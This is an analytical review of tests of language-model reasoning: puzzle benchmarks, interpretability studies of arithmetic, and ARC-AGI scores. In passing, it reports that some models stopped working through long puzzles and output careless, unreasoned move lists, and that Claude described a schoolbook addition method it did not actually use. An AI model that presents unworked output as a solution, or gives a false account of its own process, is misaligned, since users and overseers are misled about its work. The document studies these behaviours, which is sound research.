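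Lawsen's argument about output limits had to change after publication. The first version assumed that models rewrote the whole list of moves at every step, which would have used up their tokens at six or seven disks, close to where they failed. Readers objected that models don't do this. At about ten tokens per move, 64,000 tokens are enough for 12 or 13 disks, and the models had failed well before that.

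Lawsen then suggested that the models were choosing to stop early, and quoted one that wrote "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". Shojaee and colleagues answered that the first wrong move came far too soon for this. Stopping early would leave a list unfinished, but it wouldn't explain an illegal move at number 45. Their answer rules out simple truncation, but not the possibility that a model stops working out the moves and writes a careless list. Claude 3.7 Sonnet has done this with nine or more disks. It wrote that the task would take too many tokens, gave the correct algorithm, and then added a wrong list that it hadn't reasoned through.

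The Apple researchers also tested whether randomness caused the failures. Language models usually pick each token partly by chance, so the researchers made DeepSeek-R1 always take the most probable one. It failed at eight disks, slightly earlier than before. This makes bad luck an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't rule out errors that build up inside the network. The Tower of Hanoi also has only one starting position for each number of disks, so without randomness the test gives little more than one answer at each size.

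Lawsen asked several models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for a program that solves the 15-disk puzzle instead of a list of its 32,767 moves. The models used fewer than 5,000 tokens and were nearly always right, though Lawsen ran too few trials for reliable figures. This suggests that they already knew the algorithm, which would explain why supplying it didn't help. But the Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise, so the models could have written the program from memory. Their success is therefore weak evidence that they could work out a method for an unfamiliar puzzle.

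Shojaee and colleagues replied that supplying an algorithm hadn't helped with Checker Jumping either, a puzzle that seems less familiar. But the algorithm they supplied for that puzzle was a general instruction to try each legal move and back out of dead ends. That leaves almost all the work to the solver, so I'm not surprised it didn't help.

### Repaired puzzles and added tools

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro, making ten attempts at each size. For the Tower of Hanoi, they asked for a few moves at a time, each time starting from the position the model had reached. This kept the replies short, but the model still failed consistently from about eight disks. The researchers rightly inferred that output limits were not the whole problem. They also inferred that the model couldn't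 handle the complexity of the larger puzzles, but this doesn't follow, because eight disks take 255 moves, and a solver that gets each move right 99% of the time would get all of them right only 8% of the time.

When two copies of the model took turns, they began to struggle at only four disks. They usually made legal moves but went back and forth without getting closer to a solution. This failure is harder to explain by compounding errors, because the pair stopped making progress without breaking a rule.

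The River Crossing results were quite different once every puzzle had a solution. Gemini got 100 pairs across in a boat for four, which takes about 200 crossings, but had the most trouble with five pairs in a boat for three. A boat for four holds two pairs, so one pair can stay aboard and ferry the others over one pair at a time, which keeps every actor with their own agent. In a boat for three, the pairs have to split up, and few sequences of crossings are safe. The number of pairs is therefore an even worse measure of difficulty than the number of disks.

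Khan and colleagues at Pfizer argue that the models lacked tools. They gave o4-mini a Python interpreter and asked it to take 20 pairs across a river in a boat that holds four. Its first plan failed when it simulated the crossings, so it switched to another method and succeeded. Access to Python wasn't enough for GPT-4o, an older model without long reasoning, which carried out a faulty plan without checking it or noticing the fault.

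Gemini had solved the same kind of puzzle with 100 pairs and no tools, so the 20-pair result doesn't prove, as Khan and colleagues claimed, that tools let a model solve puzzles far beyond the point of collapse. Their result for five pairs and a three-person boat is stronger evidence that tools help. Without tools, o4-mini failed to solve that puzzle and sometimes called such puzzles impossible, but with Python it found a solution by systematic search.

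### From long lists to general reasoning

Shojaee and colleagues deliberately excluded tools. They compared their test to a mathematics exam in which students must integrate by hand, because the teacher already knows the answers and wants to see whether the students understand. That is a fair reason to forbid software, but a teacher who set a thousand integrals and failed everyone who made one mistake would learn more about the students' stamina than about their understanding of calculus.

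Even if no model could ever write out a thousand moves without a mistake, that would be far from enough to show that models lack generalizable reasoning. Few people could write out the 1,023 moves for ten disks flawlessly, and a sensible person who knew how would write a program to do it. The inference depends on the assumption that a system either executes an algorithm perfectly or is only matching patterns. People rely largely on rules of thumb learned from earlier problems. The useful question about them is how well those rules carry over to new problems, and a test that repeats the same two steps a thousand times reveals little about that.

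River Crossing, another puzzle in the dispute, offers better evidence of recall. In informal tests with three pairs, models seemed to do much better when the prompt used a traditional name for the puzzle, such as "missionaries and cannibals", than when it described actors and agents. The logic was the same, so the familiar name must have helped, as familiar words did in Blocksworld. Repeating this test with more trials would be more useful to the sceptics than showing again that models fail as puzzles get harder.

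### A million moves without an error

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (November 2025), Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues reported a perfect solution for 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that doesn't write out long reasoning. Their harness, MAKER, prompts the model for one move at a time. Each prompt contains the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and the model replies with the next move and the resulting position.

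MAKER gives a model the same question several times and accepts an answer once it is three votes ahead of every other. It discards replies that run past 750 tokens or have the wrong format, because the researchers had noticed that models tend to write long replies when their reasoning has gone wrong. If each reply is right with probability p, and only one wrong answer competes with the right one, a lead of k votes picks the right answer with probability 1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k). With p at 99.9% and k at 3, voting picks the wrong answer about once in a billion steps, and the chance of completing all million moves is about 99.9%, compared with practically zero without voting.

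Before the full run, Meyerson and colleagues measured how often various models got a single move wrong. The error rates hardly changed as they added disks. This is the most direct evidence that a larger tower doesn't make individual moves harder.

The model deserves credit for applying a stated rule correctly to position after position, though a few lines of ordinary code could do the same. The harness provided the strategy, divided the task into single moves, kept track of the disks and corrected errors. It didn't check moves against a known solution, so it wasn't supplying the answers as Clever Hans's questioners did.

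Meyerson and colleagues distinguish "insights", such as finding a strategy, from "execution", and they tested only execution. They add that when models aren't given a strategy, they most often suggest the one used in the test, so a model could probably have supplied it. This doesn't show whether a model would also have thought of dividing the task and holding votes. If one draws the line around the model where Harding and Sharadin do, the ability to make a million correct moves belongs to the model and harness together.

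The method also depends on errors being scattered. Pushkin and Abbé (2026) tried one move per prompt, with voting, on Checker Jumping in *LEAD*. They supplied a real strategy this time and ran OpenAI's GPT-5.2 at a low reasoning setting. The table gives the number of checkers of each colour. "Looking ahead" is their own method, in which the model also forecasts the next eight moves when its votes disagree.

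| Checkers | Moves | Solved with voting | Solved with looking ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 195 | 20% | 100% |
| 14 | 224 | 100% | 100% |
| 15 | 255 | 0% | 100% |
| 16 | 288 | 96% | 100% |
| 17 | 323 | 0% | 80% |

The score fell from perfect with 14 checkers to zero with 15 because, at a few steps, the model gave the same wrong answer more than half the time, so extra votes only confirmed the mistake. A tester who tried only those two sizes might have reported a limit on reasoning. On the hardest steps that Pushkin and Abbé examined, GPT-5.2 tended to add a checker to a long row of identical ones when it wrote out the new board, and o4-mini tended to leave one out. Different models got stuck at largely different steps, which suggests that the steps weren't inherently hard. Pushkin and Abbé propose numbering the checkers, as the Tower of Hanoi numbers its disks, but haven't tested whether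 this helps.

### What to rule out before blaming the ability

Before running any model, testers should solve every puzzle with a conventional program to find any that are impossible. Impossible puzzles are worth keeping if "no solution" counts as the right answer. Testers should also work out how many tokens a full answer takes and give the model ample room for it. Afterwards, they should read the transcripts and count separately the cases where the model declined to work through the problem and those where it tried and failed.

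To account for compounding errors, testers can start the model from random positions in puzzles of each size and ask for a single move, then for runs of 50, 100 and 200 moves. If single moves are as accurate with twelve disks as with five, the extra disks haven't made choosing a move harder. If accuracy falls as runs get longer at every puzzle size, the model has trouble sustaining a long series of correct moves. That matters for long unaided jobs, but it's a different weakness from not knowing what to do next. Scoring each chosen move separately from the model's description of the new position would also expose copying errors like those in Checker Jumping.

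Testers need a measure of difficulty that doesn't simply count moves, such as the number of positions a search program has to examine before it finds a solution. They could then compare puzzles whose solutions are equally long but take different amounts of search. They should also try every size in the range, since GPT-5.2 failed at 15 checkers and succeeded at 16. There is little point in fitting a curve to the scores before doing this. If a model fails the puzzles that need more search but solves equally long ones that need less, it probably lacks some ability to search or plan ahead in that task family. Retesting the model with a Python interpreter would show whether the lack matters in practice.

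## Arithmetic: evidence from inside the system

The tests described so far judge a system by its answers. With a neural network, researchers can also examine the calculations behind an answer and change them partway through, which Pfungst could not do with the horse he studied. Arithmetic is a good subject for testing whether such evidence can settle questions that scores leave open, because its general procedures are well known and a computer can check every answer.

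### Multiplication in 2023 and since

In 2023, long multiplication was a standard example of a surprising failure. *Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu et al., 2023) reported that GPT-4 got only 59% of three-digit by three-digit products right, and that its accuracy fell to nearly zero as the numbers grew longer.

They then trained GPT-3 on the task. They listed every product up to three digits by three or four digits by two, about 1.8 million in all, and held back a fifth of them. The trained model was almost perfect on new problems of the same sizes, so it had done more than store answers. But it failed on larger ones, even when the researchers trained it to write out its working. Long multiplication works the same way for five digits as for three, so a model that had learned the procedure should have done better. Dziri and colleagues concluded that the models were matching pieces of a calculation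 to pieces from their training data.

Those results are now out of date. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) gives later figures, where an answer counts as right if its first 15 significant digits are correct.

| Model | Addition, little or no reasoning | Addition, maximal reasoning | Multiplication, little or no reasoning | Multiplication, maximal reasoning |
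|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76.6% | 98.4% | 14.2% | 97.8% |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | 74.6% | 92.4% | 20.2% | 63.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.2% | 91.0% | 20.6% | 42.2% |

GPT-5 could multiply when it had room to reason first but mostly failed when it had to answer almost at once, as people do. OpenAI has since released stronger models, and models in everyday products often use a calculator or write a program for large calculations. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) tested models, mostly from the 2025 generation and including GPT-5, on adding two numbers of up to 100 digits. Accuracy fell well below 100% as the numbers grew, except for a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that could run code.

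A score of 97.8% could come from a general procedure with occasional slips, or from a method that happens to cover most of the numbers in the test. Wrong answers offer some clues about which it is. In *Close enough?*, Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026) gave nearly 17,000 multiplication problems to small models that had to answer immediately. When Qwen3.5-2B was wrong, it was off by only 1.1% on average. When it got the tens digit wrong, the digit still had the right parity (odd or even) 93% of the time, compared with 44% by chance. The model seems to have kept track of rough size and parity better than exact digits. But the pattern was weaker in a smaller Qwen model that got more answers right, and it was absent in models from Google and Meta. Bolton and colleagues didn't examine the models' internal calculations, so their explanation is still a guess.

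### Addition on a clock with 113 hours

On a twelve-hour clock, 9 + 5 is 2. Mathematicians call this modular addition. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small network to do it on a clock with 113 hours, where 55 + 71 is 13. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest.

The model soon got all the training problems right but did badly on the test problems, as if it had memorised the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the same training data, its test accuracy rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this late jump "grokking".

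Nanda and colleagues studied the network's weights, which are the numbers it learns in training, and its activations, which are the numbers it computes for a particular problem. Both rose and fell in regular waves as the inputs changed. From these the researchers worked out the procedure:

1. Turn each number into an angle. At frequency k, the number a becomes k × a/113 of a full circle, which the network stores as a sine and a cosine.
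2. Add the two angles with identities from school trigonometry, such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y.
3. For each possible answer, turn back by that answer's angle and take the cosine. The right answer brings the angle back to zero or to a whole number of turns, where the cosine has its highest value, 1.
4. Repeat this at five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), add up the results and choose the answer with the highest total.

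The network needs several frequencies because a single one produces near-ties. For 55 + 71, the right answer, 13, scores 1 at every frequency. The wrong answer 21 scores 0.998 at frequency 14, because eight steps of 14/113 make almost one full turn, but 21 scores −0.99 at frequency 35. If all five frequencies count equally, 13 gets a total of 5 and 21 gets about 1.4.

The researchers tested whether the network used this procedure by altering its computations. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the output sharply increased the network's loss, a measure of error that also takes confidence into account. Removing any other frequency did no harm, and removing all the others together cut the loss by 70%. The researchers also replaced the activations of 433 of the 512 neurons in the network's main calculating layer with values from simple trigonometric formulas, and accuracy didn't change.

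They could then trace the procedure back through training. It began to form after about 1,400 passes and was in place by about 9,400, before test accuracy jumped. The jump came as the training method, which favours small weights, removed the memorised answers. For thousands of passes, a test on new problems would have shown almost no sign of the developing ability. But the researchers could measure its growth only because they had already analysed the finished network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, notes that such measures are typically found in hindsight, and Nanda and colleagues say they couldn't have predicted when the jump would happen.

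Dziri and colleagues looked for a similar jump in multiplication. They trained GPT-3 for 60 passes through the training data, at a cost of $50,000, and saw none. This is weak evidence that longer training would not produce one, since Nanda's network needed thousands of passes, though over a far smaller set of problems.

*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) describes the change in Nanda's network as a move from rote memorization to "principled understanding". The principle covers a limited set of inputs, because the network can't take in a number above 112. The researchers could therefore establish that the network could add by testing every pair, but they had to look inside to learn how it did so. The score alone couldn't have shown the method, because networks can learn modular addition in at least two ways, which *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) calls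 "Clock" and "Pizza".

### A bag of partial rules

Language models learn arithmetic as a by-product of learning to predict text. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) examines how four models do arithmetic, focusing on Llama 3 8B. The problems used whole numbers up to 1,000, each of which Llama 3 8B reads as a single token, and the model had to answer immediately.

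The researchers first looked for the parts of the model that mattered for arithmetic. While the model worked on 226 − 68, they replaced one part's output with its output from a different problem, such as 21 + 17. They counted a part as important if this made the right answer less likely. To check their selection, they replaced the outputs of all the other parts with averages. The model kept 96% of its original score, on a scale where 0% is the score with every part averaged out.

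Within the selected parts, about 200 neurons in each of 16 layers accounted for most of the computation. The researchers plotted which problems activated each neuron. One neuron responded to subtractions with an answer between 150 and 180, and raised the scores of numbers in that range. Others responded to features such as an even first number. Each rule that applies to 226 − 68 slightly raises the score of 158, and together these increases make 158 the model's answer. A program matched 91% of the neurons to rules of this kind.

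The 96% measures how strongly the selected parts supported the right answer on problems the model had already solved. The 91% is the share of neurons counted as matching a rule, which required enough overlap between the problems that activated the neuron and those the rule covered. Neither percentage is the share of the model's arithmetic that the rules explain.

The researchers got closer to measuring what the rules explain by switching neurons off. Without the neurons for one rule, accuracy on problems where the rule applied fell from 95% by an average of 29 points, and it fell less on other problems. Switching off the neurons for several applicable rules at once lowered accuracy further. In another model, Pythia-6.9B, switching off 25 such neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero. This is good evidence that the rules cause the right answers.

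On average, more rule neurons applied to the problems the model got wrong than to those it got right, but their combined support for the right answer was slightly weaker. A list of the rules therefore wouldn't show which problems the model will fail.

Nikankin and colleagues conclude that language models use neither a robust algorithm nor plain memorization. Kantamneni and Tegmark, in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, describe something more like a single procedure. They found that three mid-sized language models represent numbers along a helix, a shape like a coiled spring, and they propose that the models add by rotating it, much as Nanda's network adds angles. Nikankin and colleagues regard such wave patterns as only part of the mechanism.

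The two accounts may partly describe the same thing at different levels of detail. A neuron that responds to even numbers follows a wave that repeats every two numbers. Nanda's network, the clearest example of a general procedure, also combines partial evidence, adding up five results that each leave some answers nearly tied. The important difference is that the combination works for every pair in Nanda's network but only for most problems in Llama.

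### How Claude added 36 and 59

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. It found two parallel paths. One estimated the sum at about 92, and the other used the last digits, 6 and 9, to compute the sum's last digit, 5. Together they gave 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92.

When the researchers asked Claude how it got the answer, it described the schoolbook method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens. The trace showed no such steps. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training data, and learned to do them separately. Pfungst's questioners similarly didn't know that they were moving their heads. A system's account of its own method is therefore poor evidence about that method.

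The same study found good evidence that the skill carries over to text that doesn't mention addition. The component that handles "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" was also active in a table of astronomical observations, where the model had to predict the end of a period that began at minute 6 and lasted about 39 minutes. It was active again in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the year of publication follows from the volume number and the year the journal began. When the researchers replaced this component with the one for "9 plus 9", the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

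Other models reuse addition too. Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, describes in *a geometric calculator* how Llama 3.1 8B finds the month six months after August. The model turns August into 8, adds 6 to get 14, and turns 14 into February.

### What follows from finding a mechanism

If a model's collection of partial rules gives the right answer to every sum below 1,000, the model can add numbers in that range, however untidy its method. The schoolbook method also relies on memorised facts, the sums of single digits, but it is general because the same step works for any number of columns.

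The two paths for 36 + 59 don't extend so easily to longer sums. The approximate path's estimate has to be within 5 of the true sum, or the model will choose the wrong number with the right last digit. An estimate of 92 is close enough, but 89 would have led to 85. For two ten-digit numbers, the estimate would have to be accurate to about one part in a billion. A model that adds such numbers correctly must also be doing something else, so the trace is evidence only about short sums.

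A general procedure has limits too. Nanda's network can't go beyond its 113 numbers, and a system that uses the schoolbook method can still get a long sum wrong, because small errors compound over many steps.

Knowing how a network works is most useful for choosing what to test next. *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits* (2024) discusses a small addition network that failed when a carry had to pass through several columns, as in 77778 + 22222. Only about one in 22,500 random five-digit sums has a carry that starts in the last column and passes through all the others. A random test of 1,000 sums would include one only about 4% of the time, so a network could score 100% and still have this fault. Someone who knows how the network handles carries can write such problems deliberately. That knowledge also helps with Harding and Sharadin's non-coincidence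 condition, because it shows where a lucky method and a sound one would give different answers.

The studies by Nikankin and Lindsey covered answers that models gave immediately, whereas GPT-5 did well at multiplication only when it could reason at length. A model might carry out long multiplication in its written working while using partial rules for each step. A researcher who examined only one step would find those rules but miss the general procedure, which would exist only in the sequence of steps.

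The written working may also be misleading. When GPT-3 solved four-digit by two-digit multiplication problems, a size missing from the worked examples it was trained on, Dziri and colleagues found at least one mistake in the working for 82% of its correct answers. Those answers can't have depended on every step the model wrote. In an example from *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026), Qwen3-8B multiplied 62 by 79 and correctly wrote the partial products 558 and 4,340, but gave their sum as 4,858 instead of 4,898. Further training corrected this. Even consistent working doesn't prove that the model used it, but a tester can check by changing one of the written partial products and seeing whether the final answer changes to match.

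### How much of a model researchers can explain

Arithmetic on short numbers is close to the best case for this kind of evidence. Lindsey and colleagues trace a simplified copy of the model, then test the result by intervening in the original. They say this method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that their published examples are successes that capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Nikankin and colleagues warn that they looked for rules people can recognise, and that models that read numbers one digit at a time might work differently.

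Different tools can also lead to different accounts of the same mechanism. Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* applied Anthropic's type of tool to how GPT-2, an early language model, judges which of two numbers is greater. The results differed in some respects from an earlier account of that mechanism.

Researchers disagree about how far these methods can go. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argued that the apparent disorder inside neural networks may follow a logic that researchers have misread. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) reports his example of a neuron in an image-recognition network that responds to both cars and cats, apparently because both contain a V shape. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center replied that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of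 the best models. Even if the true figure is much higher, nobody can yet check a claim of general reasoning by tracing the whole process by which a frontier model reaches its answers.

Two leading interpretability teams no longer make a complete explanation their main goal. In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced that Google DeepMind's team, which includes Nanda, was moving from ambitious reverse-engineering to more practical problems. A year later, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) described a similar change at Anthropic, whose team had long aimed to understand the mechanisms of neural networks fully. The Anthropic team now concentrates on work that can help with safety within about 18 months, such as monitoring models' internal activity. One reason is that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems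 without writing out its reasoning. As models do more of their reasoning internally, testers will learn less from the written working and will depend more on partial evidence from inside the model.

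## ARC-AGI: tasks the system cannot have practised

Testers who can't trace how a model reaches its answers can still try to control the prior knowledge it brings to the test. François Chollet designed the ARC puzzles for this purpose. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argued that skill at a task is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can raise it as far as they like by building knowledge of the task into the system or giving it far more practice than any person could get. A Go program may beat every human player after millions of practice games and still be unable to play draughts.

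Chollet therefore defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. In simplified form, it is the average of this ratio over many tasks:

(skill reached × difficulty of generalising) / (prior knowledge + experience)

The difficulty of generalising is how far the task departs from what the system was prepared for. Suppose two people reach the same standard at an unfamiliar card game, one after 10 games and the other after 1,000. If each person's prior knowledge is worth 10 games, the first person's score is divided by 20 and the second's by 1,010, so the first is rated about 50 times as intelligent on this task. A program that needed only 10 games but started with 1,000 games' worth of built-in strategy would be rated no higher than the slower person.

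Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly for a real system. The ratio also penalizes language models for being trained on more text than any person could read, even if they then learn a new game as quickly as a child. Someone who wants to know how a model will handle a new kind of problem has no reason to penalize it for its training text, as long as that text didn't include the problem.

### Coloured grids

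Chollet tried to make the comparison fair by limiting what a solver needs to know. The puzzles rely only on "core knowledge", a term from developmental psychology for what people understand from very early in life. *ARC-AGI-3* lists the knowledge its designers allow. A solver may need to know that objects hold together, move, collide and can hide one another, that shapes can be symmetrical or rotated, and that things can be inside or outside them. A solver may also need to know that objects fall, gather momentum and bounce, and that some act with intentions. The designers exclude language and cultural conventions, such as green meaning "go".

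In one of the original puzzles, each example shows a black grid with green lines on it, then the same grid with every area completely enclosed by green turned yellow. A loop with a gap in it stays black inside. The solver has to work out the rule from the examples and apply it to a new grid with different loops. The next puzzle uses another rule, so memorising this one doesn't help.

AI systems scored poorly for years on the first edition, now called ARC-AGI-1 (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence). The winner of a 2020 contest with 913 teams solved about 20% of the private puzzles, using a program that tried combinations of hand-written operations. Language models did worse, with GPT-3 scoring 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scoring 5% in 2024. The best entry in the 2024 competition reached 53.5% with "test-time training", or further training on the puzzles during the test.

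ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reports that in December 2024 OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on ARC-AGI within a cost limit of $10,000. A second configuration, using 172 times as much computing, scored 87.5%. OpenAI had trained the tested system on the public training puzzles, and later confirmed that the o3 it released was a different version.

ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025, with the same kind of grids but rules that take several steps to work out. According to Chollet and colleagues, the best competition entry that year scored 24%, at $0.20 per puzzle. Commercial models improved faster, and *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 52.9%, at $1.90 per puzzle. Human testers received $5 for each puzzle they solved, plus a fee for turning up.

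Scores on both editions are now close to the maximum. In ARC Prize's *Results* for November 2026, GPT-6.2 scored 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2. Competition entries have to run offline on limited hardware, but Faisal reports that four teams passed 85% on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles in 2026, and the best scored 91.25%.

### What solving the grids showed

A system can solve many ARC-AGI-1 puzzles without being a general reasoner. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes a small network trained from scratch on ARC puzzles alone in an hour and a half. The training data included the examples from the puzzles it would be tested on, but not the answers to those puzzles. The network scored 44% on ARC-AGI-1's public evaluation puzzles and 7% on ARC-AGI-2. As Vakde points out, every concept needed for the evaluation puzzles appears somewhere in the training puzzles, so a solver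 can do well by recombining a fairly small set of ideas.

This network is impressive by Chollet's ratio because it learned from only about a thousand puzzles. But it can't do anything except ARC, so its score is good evidence of efficient learning within one family of tasks and almost no evidence about other families.

The large models present the opposite difficulty, since they can do many things but nobody outside the companies knows how much they practised. Training on the public puzzles was allowed, since that is what the training set is for, but it means that o3 already knew the format, while most people who try an ARC puzzle have never seen one. ARC Prize suspects that later models also trained on large numbers of generated lookalikes, which would make their scores even harder to interpret.

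Practice probably isn't the whole explanation. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, as of March 2026, language models that answer without reasoning first still did badly on ARC-AGI-1, even though they had presumably been trained on the same public puzzles as other models. Exposure to the puzzles was therefore not enough, and reasoning at the time of the test made a large difference. However, training on worked solutions to similar puzzles would mainly help models that reason, so practice could still explain some of that difference.

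Many high scores also depend as much on the harness as on the model. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes a system in which separate copies of an open model write and test programs for each puzzle, and another copy inspects and revises their answers. It scored 87.22 on the ARC-AGI-2 competition's public leaderboard. Frieder attributes the result to many complementary design and training choices. Some of the ingenuity was therefore Frieder's, and the score is weak evidence of how the same model would handle a new kind of problem for which nobody had built such a system.

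ARC Prize (2025) takes a more generous view of these loops of checking and revising, writing that "refinement is intelligence". As with Poetiq's harness, whether the results are evidence of the model's general capability depends on whether the model or the harness supplied the method.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with 135 small games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The prompt for AI models begins, "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." It doesn't explain the rules or what counts as winning.

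The player therefore has to explore, form a theory of how the game works, guess the goal and plan how to reach it. One public game is a maze with guards and moving patrols, and the player learns how they behave by running into them. Nothing moves until the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help. The first level of each game is easy enough to serve as a tutorial, and later levels require the player to combine what they have learned.

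To make the games new, the designers avoided similarities to existing video games. They also compared their own games with each other, and considered two probably too alike if one program could solve both while being less than half as long as two separate programs. They tested every game with random play and aimed for levels that it would complete at most once in 10,000 tries, though they allowed some luck in the tutorials.

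Only 25 of the games are public. ARC Prize uses another 55 "semi-private" games to test commercial models through the companies' own servers, under agreements that the companies won't keep the data. The remaining 55 are for the competition, and very few people have access to them. The private games have largely different mechanics from the public ones, so practising the public games should be of limited use.

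ARC Prize doesn't accept scores on the public games as a measure of progress. To show why, it released a program that gets 100% on them by replaying human players' moves. *ARC-AGI-3* describes the private games as much more difficult than the public ones, but ARC Prize says in its testing policy that the public games are harder than the semi-private ones. GPT-5.6 Sol officially scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones, which fits the paper's description better. The contradiction matters because ARC Prize watches the gap between scores on these two sets for signs that the semi-private games have leaked.

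### The people who tested the games

Nearly 500 members of the public tried candidate games at a testing centre in San Francisco. ARC Prize paid them $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they finished. They had one attempt at each game and no instructions. About ten people tried each game, and the designers kept a game only if at least two people, working independently, finished every level.

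This is what ARC Prize means when it describes the games as 100% solvable by humans. It doesn't mean that a typical person can finish them all. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists results for each public game, which add up to 145 complete wins in 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten people who tried one game finished it, but only two out of 14 finished another.

The filter also lets some very hard games through. If only one person in ten could finish a game, a panel of ten would still have about a 26% chance of including at least two who could. But two independent wins are enough to show that people can solve a game without special training, which is what the designers wanted to show.

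### Ten actions against a hundred

A system's score depends on how many actions it takes compared with people. For each level, the number of actions in the human baseline is divided by the system's number, and the result is squared. If the baseline is 10 actions and the system takes 100, the ratio is 0.1 and the system gets 1% for the level. If it takes 20 actions, it gets 25%. Only moves in the game count, so the time a model spends thinking between them doesn't affect its score.

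The squaring is meant to discourage brute force, since a system that tries everything will eventually finish some levels. The 1% score never occurs in official tests because ARC Prize stops a run when the system has used five times the human number of actions on a level, which is 50 in this example. A system that finishes on its 50th action scores 4%, and one that would have needed 100 actions scores zero.

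Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth 1/15 of the game's score, the second 2/15, and so on up to 5/15. A system that finishes only the first four levels can't score more than 10/15, or 66.7%, however quickly it plays them. The total score is the average of the scores for all the games.

On 14 April 2026, ARC Prize changed the rule's baseline from the second-best of the about ten people who played to the median of those who finished the level. If an even number finished, the slower of the middle two sets the baseline. ARC Prize made the change because, in at least one level, a player who made an unlucky early choice had no way to match the best run afterwards.

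The other change raised the maximum score for one level from 100% to 115%, so a very good result on one level can make up for a slightly poor result on another. The maximum for a whole game is still 100%. Together the changes added about half a percentage point to scores, so they explain almost none of the later rise. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026) lists no further change to the scoring.

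### From under 1% to 100%

The table gives scores on the semi-private games. In the standard harness, a model keeps only its own notes, while the provider adapter also preserves the model's private reasoning.

| Model | Date in 2026 | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.5 | May | 0.4% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
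| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

For GPT-6 Astra, memory affected scores more than the amount of reasoning did. ARC Prize tested it at six levels of reasoning effort. In the standard harness, its scores ranged from 17.5% to 62.7%. With the adapter, they ranged from 96.7%, with reasoning effort set to "none", to 99.9%. Because all six adapter scores were so similar, the 99.9% is unlikely to have been luck.

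With the adapter and maximum effort, Astra also used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Once a leading model had figured out how a game worked, it generally played about as efficiently as a person. ARC Prize had expected action efficiency to keep distinguishing people from AI even after AI could finish the games.

The 99.9% run was much more expensive than the human testers. It cost about $18,800, or $342 for each of the 55 games, while ARC Prize paid its testers roughly $13 per game attempted, before bonuses.

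In a separate trial, ARC Prize let Astra write and run code. For the maze game, it wrote a program to find routes, then others to handle combat, predict the patrols and check its predictions against what happened. This shows that the model can build useful tools for a game nobody has explained to it. But the human testers had no computer to program and no scratch pad, so ARC Prize treats the results as the joint performance of the model and its tools.

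Some smaller models score well on the first two editions but very poorly on the third. Inkling 2 Small, from the company Thinking Machines, scored 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, but only 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. Claude Haiku 5.5 scored 89%, 61.3% and 2.82%. If solving the grid puzzles in the earlier editions had required a broad ability to work out unfamiliar rules, these models would probably have done better at the games in ARC-AGI-3. The comparison is imperfect because the games also require exploration and a long memory, and are scored more harshly. Still, the gap is a good reason not to infer that broad ability from high scores on the grids.

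### Reading the low scores again

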